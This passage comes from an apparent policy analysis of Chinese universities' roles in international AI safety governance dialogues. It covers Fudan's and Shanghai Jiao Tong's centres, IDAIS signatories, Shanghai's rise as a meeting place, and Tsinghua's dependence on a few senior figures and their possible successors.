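Fudan is the most similar to Tsinghua. Its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) opened at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 with city government support. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, visited the university the next day (Zhou, *UN officials visit Fudan University to promote AI cooperation*, 2025). Fudan's president, Jin Li, directs the centre (People's Daily, *Jin Li*, 2026). The centre also works with a UN-supported network that helps countries develop AI skills, according to CGAIG's *WAIC Forum Charts a New Course for Global AI Governance* (2026).

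Fudan has both policy scholars, such as Gao Qiqi, and computer scientists, such as Xudong Pan. Both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. On 10 March 2026, the Safe AI Forum held a workshop with CGAIG and a centre at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Nearly 20 experts discussed how to regulate frontier AI and what international agreements might look like, according to CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026). A visiting researcher at the Forum described three ways for China and the United States to verify each other's conduct, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure.

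Fudan's centre started five years after I-AIIG. The university has no Turing laureate and no equivalent of CISS's long dialogue with Brookings. Some of its foreign contacts also overlap with Tsinghua's. Gao was a founding member of Xue's expert committee and co-wrote the *Science* paper with him. Lu Chuanying, who spoke for Tongji at the workshop, is also a non-resident fellow at CISS. Heide went to Fudan to find new partners, but he met some people the Tsinghua group already knew well.

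#### Shanghai Jiao Tong University

Shanghai Jiao Tong is linked to the UN Scientific Panel through Song Haitao, who in 2019 set up the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the university and the city government support. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) credits his institute with helping to start more than 20 technology companies. He has also contributed to over 100 technical standards and leads a Chinese working group on AI and high-performance computing within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

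Song has useful contacts in developing countries. Before he organised a forum on the global AI divide in July 2025, he visited laboratories and universities in Brazil, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Institute Chief Song Haitao Sets Out China's Plan* (2025). But his background is mainly in robotics and industry. Nobody from Shanghai Jiao Tong signed the first four IDAIS statements, so Tsinghua has much more experience discussing catastrophic risk with foreign scientists.

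### Is Shanghai gaining ground?

Shanghai is clearly an international meeting place for AI. The 2026 World AI Conference had 432 foreign speakers and official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Xi attended for the first time. WAICO will have its permanent headquarters in Shanghai, which will bring foreign officials there all year. The organisation was still settling its leadership in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article from a European project on Chinese standards.

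The signatories of the IDAIS statements have also changed. In Beijing in 2024, the only Shanghai institution on the list was Yao's Qi Zhi Institute. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice. At the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had two signatories each, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI had none. Local researchers are easier to invite, so one meeting does not prove a lasting shift.

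Tsinghua has lost less from Shanghai's growth than its neighbours in Beijing have. Yao heads the Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai, and Xu Wei and He Tianxing work both there and at Tsinghua, so Tsinghua shares in that growth. Yao has said that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety and can attract experts from abroad. At a Shanghai safety forum in July 2026, Xue and Zhou spoke in the same programme as Bengio and Gill, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

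The UN panel seat and WAICO should not be given too much weight. Song sits on the panel as an individual, and another Chinese member, Wang Jian, comes from Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. WAICO is an intergovernmental body and may deal mostly with training and infrastructure. It would be a bigger threat to Tsinghua's position if a foreign safety institute chose the Shanghai AI Laboratory for regular joint tests, because technical cooperation could then develop without Yao or Xue.

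### The cost of relying on a few people

Yao was 78 in July 2025. Fu left the foreign ministry in 2013, and her contacts there will become less useful as her former colleagues retire. A dialogue that depends on either of them could quickly lose access if that person falls ill or retires, or if the political mood in Beijing changes.

Foreigners can also get a false impression of Chinese opinion. Someone who mostly meets Yao and Zhang will hear that people may lose control of AI. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who mostly met security scholars, came away thinking that the Chinese side doubted that general AI would arrive soon. Both impressions may accurately reflect the people they met, but neither reliably shows what company engineers, provincial officials or experts who speak little English think.

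New participants would reduce these problems, but they need time to earn trust. The organisers accept junior people. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed three of the first four IDAIS statements. Tsinghua could send its own younger researchers too.

### Possible successors

Generational change has gone furthest in policy and security. Xiao Qian wrote the most detailed Tsinghua proposal for the official talks with the United States. CISS reported that after the 2026 World AI Conference she hosted a podcast on WAICO and the chances of cooperation with Washington, and that her guests included Fudan's Yao Xu. Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting also write about the security talks under their own names. At I-AIIG, Liang Zheng speaks for the institute abroad and helps run its UN hub.

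A successor is harder to identify among the computer scientists. He Tianxing signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Xu signed in Shanghai and presented his work on testing to foreign officials in July 2026. Both know the technical problems well, but they work in two institutes that Yao heads, so foreigners may still see them more as his colleagues than as leaders in their own right. Jingyu Wang, an assistant researcher at Tsinghua, is also listed as a participant in the 2025 Singapore conference on safety research, SCAI (2025). This suggests wider participation but is little evidence of who might take over.

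AIR has a new dean, Yang Liu, but Zhang still represents it at the dialogues, and Liu did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. For the 2026 London meeting, Tsinghua IIIS named only Yao and Zhang as Tsinghua signatories, the same two as at Ditchley Park in 2023. Yao has signed every IDAIS statement so far.
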